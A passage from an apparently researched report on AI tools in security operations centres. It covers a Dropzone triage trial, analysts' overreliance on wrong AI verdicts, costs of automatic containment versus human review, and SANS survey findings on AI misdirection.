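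The Alliance's summary names no sponsor for the study and doesn't report whether Dropzone ever gave a wrong verdict. The second omission matters more because, if Dropzone was right in both scenarios, the trial didn't test whether analysts could reject a wrong verdict. In Bono's phishing trial, the analysts did better overall with an agent but missed 46% of the attacks that it had labeled harmless.

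After using Dropzone, 94% of participants had a more positive view of AI in security. This is weak evidence that they used it well, since people in other experiments have preferred designs that led them to accept wrong advice more often.

A product like this gives the analyst the records it has gathered, a verdict and a written explanation. Comparing people with and without the product can't show which of these helped. The records probably account for a good part of the gain. Eilertsen and colleagues' models went from never recognising an attack to usually recognising it once they had the search results, and the Eindhoven tool helped junior analysts find relevant evidence without offering a verdict.

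A trial could separate the effects of the records, the verdict and the explanation by giving every analyst the same records, then adding the verdict for some and the verdict with its explanation for others. Tsegai and colleagues leave to future work how analysts would use AIDA's ledger.

### Letting software contain the attack

An agent that doesn't wait for an analyst can respond sooner. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, compared human review with automatic containment (such as cutting off a machine or an account) on a simulated company network.

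| | Automatic containment | A person reviews every alert |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained | 17 | 32 |
| Median time to contain | 8.9 minutes | 28.7 minutes |
| Human reviews a day | 6 | 76 |

The software took 16 actions a day, and two of them hit harmless activity that resembled an attack. At $10 a review, automation saves $700 a day. If each wrongful action costs $1,000, the figure used earlier for wrongly removing a file, the two mistakes cost $2,000 a day, which is more than the saving.

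The software's failure to contain 15 attacks that human review contained is a bigger loss. If each uncontained attack costs $10,000, acting 20 minutes sooner would have to save about $8,800 on each of the 17 attacks the software did contain to make up for this. It could save that much with ransomware that encrypts a machine every few seconds, but not with an intruder who spends weeks looking around.

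Real networks have far fewer attacks than this simulation. If attacks were 100 times rarer and harmless activity stayed the same, the software would still take two wrongful actions a day but only about one correct action a week. Canale recommends automatic action only in a narrow set of cases where the software's confidence is high and a mistake would have little effect.

### What security staff report

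Many SOCs have adopted AI tools without defining how to use them. SANS (2026), a security training organisation, surveyed 444 practitioners and found that 79% of SOCs use AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow. Crowley (2026) reports in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* that most people use the tools individually, without consistent checks, and warns of "confident, well-formatted output that no one has the expertise to challenge". If analysts consult a chatbot privately, the SOC also has no record of which verdicts came from the chatbot and can't measure how often those verdicts were wrong.

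In a separate SANS survey of 536 IT and security professionals, 63% saw significant shortcomings when AI detects or responds to threats, according to Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks turns out to be a skeptical human*. They complained of false positives, trouble with new threats, and confident but wrong answers. A third of the security leaders surveyed named the tools' lack of transparency as a top concern, according to SANS.

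Two-thirds of practitioners said AI guidance had misdirected them at least once in the past year, and 9% said it had happened more than twenty times. These figures aren't error rates, because someone who consults a very accurate AI tool fifty times a day could still be misdirected twenty times a year. They also include only the mistakes that people noticed.
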